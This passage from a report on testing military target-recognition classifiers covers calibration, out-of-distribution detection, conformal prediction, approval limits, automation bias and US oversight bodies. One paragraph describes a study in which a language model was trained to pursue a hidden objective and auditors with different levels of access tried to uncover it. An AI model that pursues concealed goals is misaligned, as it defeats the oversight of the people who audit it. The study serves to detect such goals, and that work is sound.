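| 90% | 11.0% | 13.8% | 4.2% |
| 100% | 13.8% | 13.8% | 13.8% |

A useless score ranks the images at random, so the answered images have the same error rate as the rest. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) explains that the curve is then a flat line at the overall error rate. A perfect score would rank every wrong label below every right one, so the error rate would stay at zero until the program had answered 86.2% of the images.

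The curve for steep views is nearly flat. If the program answers only when its confidence is at least 0.90, it answers half of the steep images and gets 50% of those wrong, compared with 56% when it answers all of them. These 25 errors make up most of the 36 that remain among the answered images. The angle predicts these errors better than the confidence score does, so passing the remaining steep images to an analyst as well would leave 550 answered images with 11 errors, an error rate of 2%.

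Calibration and ranking are separate properties, as *ShiftGuard* (2026) notes. Halving every score would ruin the calibration but leave the curve unchanged, because the images would stay in the same order. Conversely, a program that reported 86% for every image in the example would have an ECE of almost zero but a completely flat curve. Partly for this reason, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) relies mainly on other measures, including the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, counted as 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. It is about 0.12 for the constant score and 0.11 for the program in the table. The difference is small, so the curve shows the problem more clearly.

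Some suppliers may quote the area under the curve. This area depends on the classifier's overall error rate as well as on the ranking, so an accurate classifier with a poor confidence score can have a smaller area than a less accurate one with a good score. The tester should also draw a separate curve for launchers. If the classifier labels a launcher as a truck with 95% confidence, no analyst will see the image. A few such errors among thousands of trucks barely change the overall curve.

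### Vehicles missing from the reference images

Some images are hard to classify for reasons the supplier could have known in advance. In Shaya's experiment, some vehicle types had no training images at the test angle. At a gap of 45 degrees, the network labelled only 9.0% of the images of these types correctly and labelled 89.5% as a well-covered type. Well-covered types made up 98% of its wrong labels for these images, compared with the 77% expected if it had chosen wrong labels at random.

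Shaya calls these results confident misidentifications, but the experiment recorded only labels, not confidence scores. If the wrong labels had low confidence, an ordinary threshold would have sent many of them to an analyst. Someone needs to repeat the experiment and record the scores. A tester can run the same test on a delivered product if the supplier discloses which classes lack training images at which angles. The tester then photographs objects from those classes at the missing angles and plots the risk-coverage curve for those images.

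Shaya's proposed safeguard, deferring to an analyst when the angle gap is large, doesn't depend on the confidence score, but it's hard to decide which classes to check. If the program has reference images of trucks at 15 and 60 degrees but of launchers only at 15, it may label a launcher seen at 60 degrees as a truck. The angle gap for trucks is zero, so a rule that checks only the reported class misses the error. A rule that checks every class on the list sends every image taken at 60 degrees to an analyst, including the 68.6% of images of well-covered types that Shaya's network labelled correctly. The system could check only classes with at least, for example, 5% confidence, but this works only if the network gives the correct class at least that much confidence, which Shaya didn't measure. A buyer who worries mainly about missing launchers may reasonably prefer to send all the 60-degree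 images to an analyst until the supplier adds the missing reference images.

### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Most changes can't be detected by checking a number like the depression angle. Some products therefore include an out-of-distribution detector, which flags images unlike the training data. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), a review, says such detectors have received relatively little attention in remote sensing.

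Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, tested one on military radar images. Most of them work at US Navy and Air Force laboratories. They trained 50 networks on simulated images of ten MSTAR vehicles, with heavy random noise added to make the networks less sensitive to details of the simulation. The detector works in four steps:

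1. Run each reference image through the network and record the 256 numbers in its last hidden layer, scaled to a standard length.
2. Measure the distance from each set of numbers to its nearest neighbour among the other reference images.
3. Set a cutoff that only 1% of these distances exceed.
4. Flag any new image whose distance to the nearest reference image is above the cutoff.

The detector flagged all 7,200 photographs of small objects and all 7,200 images of pure noise, so it recognised inputs that had nothing to do with the task. The results on radar images of vehicles were less helpful. These are the figures for two of the four networks that Rainey and colleagues examined closely:

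| Test images | Network A: flagged | Network A: accuracy | Network D: flagged | Network D: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, without added noise | 66% | 98% | 91% | 93% |
| Real, at about 15° | 30% | 69% | 32% | 87% |
| Real, at about 30° | 88% | 26% | 96% | 81% |

Rainey and colleagues conclude that the share of flagged images can't be used as a substitute for accuracy, and the table supports them. Network A labelled almost all the simulated images correctly, although the detector flagged two thirds of them. At 30 degrees, the detector flagged slightly more images for network D than for network A, but D was three times as accurate. The accuracy figures at 30 degrees are rough because that set had only 114 images of two vehicle types, but the results on the simulated images support the same conclusion.

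The flags were still useful for choosing which images to check within one set. Among the real images at about 15 degrees, network D was right on 92% of the unflagged images and 78% of the flagged ones. All four networks were less accurate on flagged images, by between 10 and 24 percentage points. If the system had sent D's flagged images to an analyst, the analyst would have received 32% of the images and 56% of the errors. A random selection of the same size would have contained about 32% of the errors. However, more than three quarters of the images sent to the analyst would already have had the right label.

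This detector uses the network's internal numbers, so an outside tester can't build it. If the supplier builds it and the product shows its flags, the tester can compare the classifier's error rates on flagged and unflagged images in each condition. A test that uses only random noise or photographs of household objects would make almost any detector look good.

### Sets of labels with a guarantee

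Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels, such as "launcher or truck", that contains the true one with a chosen probability. It works with any classifier that shows a confidence for every class. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the standard recipe. With 99 labelled calibration images and a target of 90%, it works as follows:

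1. For each calibration image, subtract the confidence in the true class from 1. An image of a launcher with 70% confidence in "launcher" gets a score of 0.30.
2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the cutoff. In general, with n images and a target t, the position is (n + 1) × t, rounded up.
3. For a new image, include every class whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

If the cutoff is 0.85, the set includes every class with a confidence of at least 15%. An image rated 90% launcher, 7% truck and 3% tank gets the set "launcher". One rated 50%, 40% and 10% gets "launcher or truck".

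If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, the score of its true class is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking of all 100 scores. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, which puts it no higher than the cutoff. This holds even if the classifier is badly calibrated, though a poor classifier produces larger sets.

The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the tester might have drawn. With 99 calibration images, the true rate varies from set to set with a standard deviation of about 3 points, according to the formula in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025), so about a third of testers would end up below 87% or above 93%. With 999 images, the standard deviation is about 1 point.

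Coverage is also an average over all images. If the sets contain the true label for 98% of 900 oblique images and 18% of 100 steep ones, the overall rate is exactly 90%. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, describe an extreme case where a model has memorised 90% of the images and fails on all the others. They propose training another model to predict when the classifier is wrong and using its output to enlarge the sets for those images. This requires labelled images from the new conditions, which the tester often lacks.

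The guarantee doesn't hold if images in use differ from the calibration images. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) calibrated a tumour classifier on 1,000 tissue images. The sets met their target on other images from the same clinics but missed it on images from two new clinics. They also missed it when the researchers changed only how common each class was. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new clinics solved the problem there. For skin images, the sets met the overall target but fell short for melanoma, the class that doctors least want to miss.

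Even small changes in the data can matter. Researchers collected the photographs in CIFAR-10.1 to match the well-known CIFAR-10 set as closely as possible, yet *Backward Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) found that the share of prediction sets without the true label at least doubled on them. *Multi-source conformal prediction* (2026) tested a method designed for such changes on satellite photographs from around the world. Its prediction sets included the true label 88.6% of the time, close to the intended 90%, but the method did less well in Asia and Europe. The sets also contained a median of about seven of the 62 possible labels, too many for most decisions about a military target.

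The guarantee doesn't apply separately to sets with a single label. Mehrtens and colleagues give a two-class example in which a program can reach 90% coverage by returning both classes for 90% of the images and a single wrong class for the other 10%, so every single-label answer is wrong. If the operator will act on single labels, the tester should measure their error rate directly. The tester should also calibrate launchers separately, with at least 99 images of launchers, so that good results on trucks can't make up for missed launchers. No set can contain the true label of a combine harvester if harvesters aren't on the class list.

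### Estimating accuracy without labels

After deployment, the military has plenty of images but seldom learns the right labels. Several methods try to estimate a classifier's accuracy from unlabelled images alone. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, and *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describe the main ones. Each depends on an assumption that nobody can check without labels:

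| Method | How it estimates accuracy or error | What has to stay true |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | Takes the mean confidence as the accuracy | The scores are calibrated in the new conditions |
| Threshold | Finds the confidence below which the share of labelled images equals their error rate, then counts the field images below it | The same scores go with the same error rates |
| Weighting | Gives more weight to labelled images that resemble the field images | An image with given features is as likely as before to show a given class |
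| Disagreement | Counts how often another network gives a different label | The two networks rarely make the same mistake |
| Class mix | Compares the classifier's outputs with the known shares of the classes | The classes are as common as before |

In the invented example, average confidence gives an estimated error rate of 14.5% on the steep images, where the true rate is 56%. The threshold method does no better. On the oblique images, 9% of labels are wrong and 10% have a confidence below 0.70, so 0.70 is close to the right threshold. On the steep images, 10% of labels also have a confidence below 0.70, so the method estimates that about 10% are wrong.

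Zang and colleagues found errors of this size with real radar data. They used 71 recordings of buoys and ships from a radar on the Chinese coast, in seas from fairly calm to rough, with some simulated targets added. They trained eight networks on one recording each and tried to estimate each network's error rate on the other 70. They grouped the results by the true error rate and gave every group equal weight, so the many easy recordings didn't dominate. When the task was only to tell targets from sea, average confidence was off by 32 percentage points and the threshold method by 27. The estimated error rates were usually too low, and they were furthest off where the network made the most errors and a warning mattered most.

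Zang and colleagues proposed two methods based on the class mix that were off by only 4 and 2 points. With five classes, the errors rose to 10 and 6 points, compared with 31 to 38 points for the older methods. But the radar watched the same buoys throughout, so the share of each class probably changed little between recordings, which suits these methods well.

On a battlefield, the mix of vehicles can change overnight. Suppose a program labels vehicles with nearly 100% confidence, and 10% of the vehicles in the labelled data are launchers. The enemy then moves in more launchers, raising their share to 20%, and the program misses half of them. It still reports 10% launchers, so a method that compares only the class mix estimates an error rate of about zero, when the true rate is 10%. If the program had found all the launchers, the same method would have estimated an error rate of 10%, even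 though there were no errors.

Before anyone relies on such a method for monitoring, a tester can check it by hiding the labels of the independent test set, running the method on each condition separately, and comparing its estimates with the true error rates. The check should include conditions in which the classifier does badly and image mixes with more and fewer launchers than usual. Labeling even a few field images, where possible, is usually better than relying on the method. If an analyst with reliable records labels 100 randomly chosen steep images and finds 56 errors, the 95% interval for the error rate runs from 46% to 65%, which is enough to reject the estimate of 14.5%.

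## Deciding whether the evidence justifies use

Suppose the launcher program has passed its tests. It met every limit in its claim on images the developer had never seen, it stayed accurate when testers changed the ground, and it reported lower confidence where it made more errors. But nobody can explain how it recognises a launcher, and experts disagree on whether an armed force may rely on such a program.

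### The case for judging by tested behaviour

A buyer can argue that good test results justify using a classifier even if nobody knows how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin on similar grounds. It went on sale in 1899, and they could see that it worked, but pharmacologists only found out how it relieves pain in 1971. A wrong label does the same harm whatever produced it, and testers can count wrong labels directly. Explanations are much harder to check and can look convincing when they are false. For example, saliency maps highlighted a watermark even for networks that had never seen one in training.

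*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* gives another reason to start from behaviour. The same training can produce networks that behave differently, so studying the data, the training procedure or the network design doesn't settle how the finished model behaves. Querying the model shows how it behaves, at least on the inputs the tester tries. The paper compares this to crash-testing a car. A tester can also query a model about situations that haven't happened yet, and can reuse the same test after the developer redesigns the network.

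The comparison with aspirin has a weakness, though, because a battlefield can change within a week and the enemy has good reasons to change it. What doctors had learned about aspirin stayed true because human bodies worked much the same way in 1970 as in 1900.

### The case for requiring an explanation

Lindelauf and Meerveld, who both work on data science for the Dutch armed forces, argue in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box* (2025) that militaries need to clearly understand what happens inside the systems they use. They see a gap between what defence companies advertise and what works in complex operations, and they note that companies often keep their methods secret to protect their competitive advantage. They suggest that a system could stay closed to the market but open to trusted government partners under strict contracts. They also want armed forces to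 train their own experts, since access is of little use to a buyer who can't interpret what it reveals.

The best argument for this view is that a classifier can give right answers for wrong reasons. If the launcher program relies partly on the gravel under the launchers, a test will reveal this only if someone thinks to change the ground. A good explanation of how the program reaches its answers could reveal the problem before the program misses an enemy launcher parked on grass.

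But Lindelauf and Meerveld also concede that explanations for object detectors depend heavily on the network, its training data and where it is used, and that these explanations often get worse when the data change. An explanation may therefore be least reliable in new conditions, where the buyer most needs it.

### The legal question

The law of war bans indiscriminate attacks, and many states have lawyers review a new weapon before they adopt it. In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), William Boothby, a former deputy director of legal services in Britain's Royal Air Force, asks whether good test results are enough for such a review if nobody knows how the system reaches its answers, since the same hidden logic could later produce a disastrous error.

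He mostly raises questions, but he expects states to treat trust as a matter of degree. They would set a required level for each kind of use, based on the harm a mistake could do, and testers would measure whether a system reaches it. The numerical limits in the launcher claim work this way. He also points out that strictly requiring explanations could make some existing weapons unlawful, and that a state fighting for its survival is unlikely to give up a technology that helps it.

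People make mistakes too, but Boothby considers it important that investigators can usually find out what went wrong after a human error and learn from it, while with AI this may take too long or be impossible. A buyer can reduce this problem by having the system store every image with its label, its confidence score and the version of the program. Investigators could then reproduce the error and test what caused it.

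He goes too far in demanding that testers have a complete list of the factors that can make a system fail and test for all of them. Nobody can write such a list for a learned classifier, so none would pass.

### What happens in new conditions

Neither test results nor explanations automatically carry over to new conditions. Suppose the supplier shows that the launcher program mainly uses the outline of the vehicle's shadow. All the tests took place at depression angles from 15 to 30 degrees, so they provide no evidence about how the program performs at 75 degrees. But evaluators can infer from the explanation that the program will probably fail there, because there is very little shadow at that angle.

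Now suppose the explanation is that the program uses the bright corners of the launch tube, which are still visible at 75 degrees. This makes success more plausible, but the corners may look different from above, or the program may also need the shadow, so only a test can show whether it works at that angle. An explanation can therefore be a good reason to exclude a condition or to test it first, but a poor reason to approve a condition nobody has tested. For most classifiers, it makes sense to require tests in every approved condition and to use explanations to choose better tests.

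### What each further level of access adds

The more access testers have, the more of these questions they can answer:

| Access | What it adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | Error rates, background swaps and condition sweeps | How close a right answer came to being wrong |
| Confidence scores | Calibration, a threshold for referral and a more efficient search for failures | Whether the score will still warn of errors in new conditions |
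| Documentation | Training angles, known failures and the developer's own test results | Whether the account is true and complete |
| Training data | Overlap with the test images, missing conditions and possible shortcuts | Whether this particular model uses the shortcuts |
| Weights | Stronger attacks and separate tests of each part | How the model behaves in conditions nobody has tried |

Training data can also help a tester judge a supplier's claims. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) discusses a South Korean anti-tank missile whose algorithm reportedly learned from more than 800,000 frames. Played at the speed of a cinema film, these would last about nine hours. The developer may have chosen the frames carefully, but a tester can't tell from the number alone how many different vehicles or places they show. A tester with access to the images could count them.

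A tester who has the model's weights can calculate which small changes to an image would most reduce the score of the correct class. Casper and colleagues report that for image models, such attacks find weaknesses much more effectively than unguided querying. The tester can also examine parts of the product separately. For example, if the supplier has added a filter that rejects blurred images before they reach the network, the tester can test how the network performs without it.

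### Whether queries are enough

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* disagrees with Casper and colleagues mainly about how much access an auditor needs beyond queries. Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of queries can guarantee how a system will behave unless the tester makes further assumptions. For the launcher program, one such assumption is that future images will resemble the test images. Casper and colleagues want testers to have more access whenever the stakes call for closer scrutiny.

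*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* says that queries aren't always sufficient, but that full access to the development process is often unnecessary. One reason it gives is that auditors can't design a separate procedure for every system. That is a good reason when a city has to check many companies' hiring software, the paper's main example, but a weaker one when an armed force buys a few classifiers and may use them to choose targets.

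The paper also proposes treating an audit as a statistical test, so the tester has to decide what to presume before seeing the evidence. Suppose the program makes one false alarm on 1,000 independent buses, and the limit is 0.1%. The program passes if the tester presumes that it meets the limit, because a program exactly at the limit would make one error on average. With the same result, it fails if the tester presumes that it doesn't meet the limit, because the 95% upper bound on its error rate is 0.47%. For a program that could get a bus full of people killed, the supplier should have to prove that it meets the limit.

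This also helps the tester decide how much access to request. For instance, if the tester can't rule out that the supplier trained on some of the test images, the test result proves little until the tester has seen the training data or collected new images.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) later compared levels of access directly. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to identify it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. The result supports Casper and colleagues, although four teams are a small sample, they may have differed in skill, and a language model is very different from an image classifier.

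Suppliers worry that testers will leak their secrets, but Casper and colleagues describe several ways to reduce this risk. A supplier can run the testers' analyses on its own computers without handing over the weights, or let the testers work in a secure room on its premises. Nuclear inspectors already visit sensitive sites, and financial auditors sign contracts with penalties for leaks. If the supplier still refuses full access, the test report should state what access the testers had, so that the person deciding on use doesn't mistake a test based only on queries for a full inspection.

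### Writing a limited approval

The decision should state exactly what the evidence supports. For the launcher program, it might read:

> Analysts may use version 4.1 of the program to look for launchers in single images from this model of radar, over open desert, at depression angles from 15 to 30 degrees and with the confidence threshold at 0.80. They may not use it in towns, woodland or snow. Nobody may treat a vehicle or an area as safe because the program reported no launcher. The system sends an image to an analyst without a label if the angle is outside the approved range or the confidence is below 0.80. This approval ends after 12 months, or earlier if anyone changes the model, the threshold, the radar, its software or the processing of its images. It also ends if the enemy starts using a new type of launcher or decoy. Testers must then repeat the tests.

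The approval names a purpose because the same error can have very different consequences. Wood and colleagues note that a system that sorts intelligence and one that nominates targets can make the same mistakes, but those of the second lead more directly to a strike. If a commander wants to use the launcher program to guide a missile, the old approval doesn't cover that use, even if the images are identical. Boothby writes that changing a weapon's intended use requires new legal advice.

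The system can enforce some of the limits. It has the depression angle, location and version number for each image, so it can withhold a label when any of these falls outside what was approved. It can't reliably detect snow or a new kind of decoy, so the approval must also name a person who checks for these and can suspend use. The limit on missed launchers covers only launchers without camouflage nets, and both the system and that person may fail to detect nets in the area. This is one reason for the rule against treating an area as safe because the system reported no launchers there.

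The referral rule also has to fit the number of analysts. If the program sees 2,000 vehicles an hour and refers 15% of them, analysts receive 300 images an hour. At 30 seconds each, these take 2.5 hours to check. A single analyst would have to spend 12 seconds on each image or leave most of them unchecked. If the buyer can't provide more analysts, it should limit the area the program searches.

### Retesting after a change

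An update can leave the overall score unchanged and still make the program fail its claim. Suppose testers run the old and new versions on the same 1,000 launchers, half of them seen from 15 to 22 degrees and half from 22 to 30:

| Version | Found, 15–22° | Found, 22–30° | Found overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 460 of 500 (92%) | 460 of 500 (92%) | 92% |
| New | 500 of 500 (100%) | 420 of 500 (84%) | 92% |

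The claim requires 90% in both ranges, so the new version does not meet it. Old test images are good for finding such losses, but testers should also confirm the new version's error rates on fresh images before they approve it.

A change to the radar's software needs a different test, because the old images came from the old software. If the testers kept the raw radar echoes, they can process them again with the new software and compare the program's labels for the old and new images. Otherwise they have to fly again to collect new data.

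Not every change requires the whole programme of tests. If the supplier only changes the colour of a button, testers can confirm that the weights and settings are unchanged and run a short check. But the testers should decide which changes are minor, because the supplier has an interest in calling them all minor.

### How operators can undo a sound test

An approval can also turn out to be wrong because the people who check the program's reports behave differently in service than in the test. Suppose the program sends analysts 95 true reports and 10 false ones each time. In the test, the analysts had plenty of time and rejected eight of the false reports, so two got through. In service, they have come to trust the program and reject only two, so eight get through. The program's error rates are the same, but four times as many false reports reach the commander.

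This tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily is called automation bias. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured it in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced rated 80% and 20% correctly.

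The study compares readings made after right and wrong suggestions, not readings made with and without suggestions, so part of the gap may come from some images being harder than others. Radiologists also aren't military analysts, but they are trained to interpret difficult images. Wrong suggestions seem to have misled even the experienced ones, so it would be optimistic to expect a tired analyst in a war to do much better.

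Wood and colleagues, who offer no measurements, expect a related problem with systems that recommend targets, because these systems let people hand over the hardest part of the decision, which is whom to kill. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, also warn of the opposite problem. If nobody has mapped how a system fails, its operators learn to distrust it and may stop using it. In the example, analysts who rejected 40 of the 95 true reports would invalidate the test just as thoroughly.

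A unit can reduce automation bias by having analysts record their own label before they see the program's. This takes more time, so the unit might do it only for reports that could lead to a strike. It can also measure the bias in service by mixing reports known to be false into the real ones, much as airports insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage. If analysts accept 30 of 50 false reports, their acceptance rate is 60%, with a 95% interval from 46% to 72%. Someone must remove the false reports before they can lead to any action.

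### Monitoring when the truth is known only for reported targets

After deployment, a patrol or a drone may inspect the vehicles the program reported, but not the others. The force can therefore measure precision, but not how many targets the program misses.

Suppose the program classifies 5,200 vehicles and labels 200 of them as launchers. The force checks all 200 and finds 180 real launchers, so precision is 90%. The program may have missed two launchers or 200 among the 5,000 vehicles the force didn't check.

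To find out, the force picks 500 of the 5,000 unreported vehicles at random and checks them carefully. It finds two missed launchers. That is 0.4% of the sample, so the best estimate for all 5,000 is 20. But two is a small number, and chance could easily have made it one or five. The 95% interval for the rate runs from about 0.05% to 1.44%, which means roughly 2 to 72 missed launchers:

| Missed launchers | Sensitivity |
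|---|---|
| 2 | 180 of 182 (99%) |
| 20 | 180 of 200 (90%) |
| 72 | 180 of 252 (71%) |

The claim requires a sensitivity of at least 90%, so this check can't show whether the program still meets it. With 2,000 checked vehicles and eight missed launchers, the estimate would again be 20, but the range would shrink to between 9 and 39, putting sensitivity between 82% and 95%.

The force can save effort by checking a larger share of the vehicles that are more likely to be missed launchers. Suppose 400 of the 5,000 unreported vehicles have a launcher confidence of at least 20%. The force checks all 400 and finds 16 missed launchers, then checks a random 500 of the other 4,600 and finds none. By the rule of 3/n, there are probably at most 28 missed launchers among the 4,600, so the total is probably between 16 and 44. This range is about as narrow as the one from 2,000 random checks, but the force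 needs only 900 checks to get it. The force can use this method only if the product shows its confidence scores.

All these estimates assume that the force chose the vehicles it checked at random. If it checks only vehicles close to its own bases, the result applies to those areas, and the program may miss more launchers elsewhere. The checks must also be accurate, and analysts who look again at the same image may overlook the same camouflaged launcher that the program missed. If they notice only half of the missed launchers, the best estimate in the first example rises from 20 to 40. An image from another sensor or a visit on the ground is a better check, but in a war the force may be able to do this for only a few vehicles.

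The approval should state in advance what happens if the result is unclear. In the first example, the force could keep using the program while it checks more vehicles, or suspend it until those checks show that sensitivity is at least 90%. Continuing seems reasonable if the program only helps analysts search through images. If planners rely on it to find the launchers that threaten a convoy, suspending it would be safer.

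### Who tests classifiers in the United States

Suppliers test their own classifiers first. The military service that buys one then runs developmental tests to see whether it meets the requirements, and a separate organisation within the service runs operational tests with typical users. For larger programmes, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the operational tests. The Pentagon has cut this office since it wrote DoD Manual 5000.101.

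CDAO, the office behind the JATIC testing tools, also sets policy on responsible AI, which the services and agencies must carry out. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, reported on how well this arrangement works. Since August 2025, CDAO has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of the deputy secretary.

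The same under secretary runs the new Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute, including testing requirements. The Department of War (2026) set up the board in a strategy issued on 9 January 2026, which lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" to faster use of AI. The strategy also states that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth said the department now treats barriers in testing as operational risks.

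The board can't waive the law that requires operational tests of major weapon programmes before full production, but many classifiers are software added to existing systems and may not count as major programmes. DoD Manual 5000.101 is department policy, so the board can probably waive its rules for AI, including the independent test dataset, wherever no statute requires the same thing. That doesn't mean the board has waived a test for any classifier. Soldiers may die while a useful classifier waits for approval, but a waiver doesn't produce the missing evidence. If the board waives a test in snow, the approval should exclude use in snow.

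The strategy tells programme managers to demand modular systems with open interfaces and enough documentation for other companies to connect to them. A tester could use those interfaces to send test images to a classifier.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) calls for the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also requires that AI used for national security be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and that agencies test it. It defines reliability as performing as required "under given conditions", and robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including some outside the intended ones. Tests within the approved conditions can support a claim of reliability. Showing robustness also requires tests outside those conditions, which a condition sweep can provide.

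The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify a system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. This supports the rule that any change to the model ends the approval, because testers can't retest a change they don't know about.

Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum doesn't name an office responsible for assurance or provide money for it. The objection is mostly fair, but the memorandum does assign one important task. The secretary of war (working through the director of the National Security Agency) and the director of national intelligence had 120 days to submit standard testing methods, a deadline that fell on 3 October. The methods will be published only "where appropriate", so outsiders may never see all of them.

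The GAO report suggests that too few people are available to do this work. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that CDAO had filled only three of its ten authorised positions for responsible AI by February 2026. *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that CDAO thought it was unlikely to fill the others during its restructuring.

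GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Seven respondents said they would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three didn't know whether anyone would. Four of the ten had not identified operational risks. The projects included automatic target recognition, but ten projects out of at least 378 can't show how common these gaps are. The survey also took place in summer 2025, before the new strategy.

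Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that an Air Force respondent said suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics, a problem that directly concerns black-box testing. Porter and colleagues had described the same problem in 2020. GAO recommended that CDAO address its staffing needs and write a charter for the department's council on responsible AI, which hadn't met from late 2024 until August 2025. The department agreed to both recommendations.

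### NATO's principles

NATO's 2021 AI strategy, revised in 2024, contains six principles for responsible use. Under the reliability principle, a system should have explicit, well-defined uses and be tested within them throughout its life, which is close to a limited approval with retesting. Under another principle, AI should be "appropriately understandable and transparent", so NATO asks for some degree of explanation as well as tests.

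The principles set no error limits and don't define how much explanation is appropriate. Member states run their own tests and make their own decisions, so a classifier could pass in one state and fail in another on the same evidence if the two set different limits. Most member states also have a legal duty to review new weapons under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States hasn't joined.

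### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, a US airstrike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Pentagon began an investigation in March, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, but had not published the results by 23 October.

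The findings made public by then don't establish whether a classifier labelled the school or, if so, how. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. This is a press report, not an inquiry's published finding. Even if accurate, it wouldn't show that a classifier had misread an image, because a recommendation can also come from an outdated record of a building's use.
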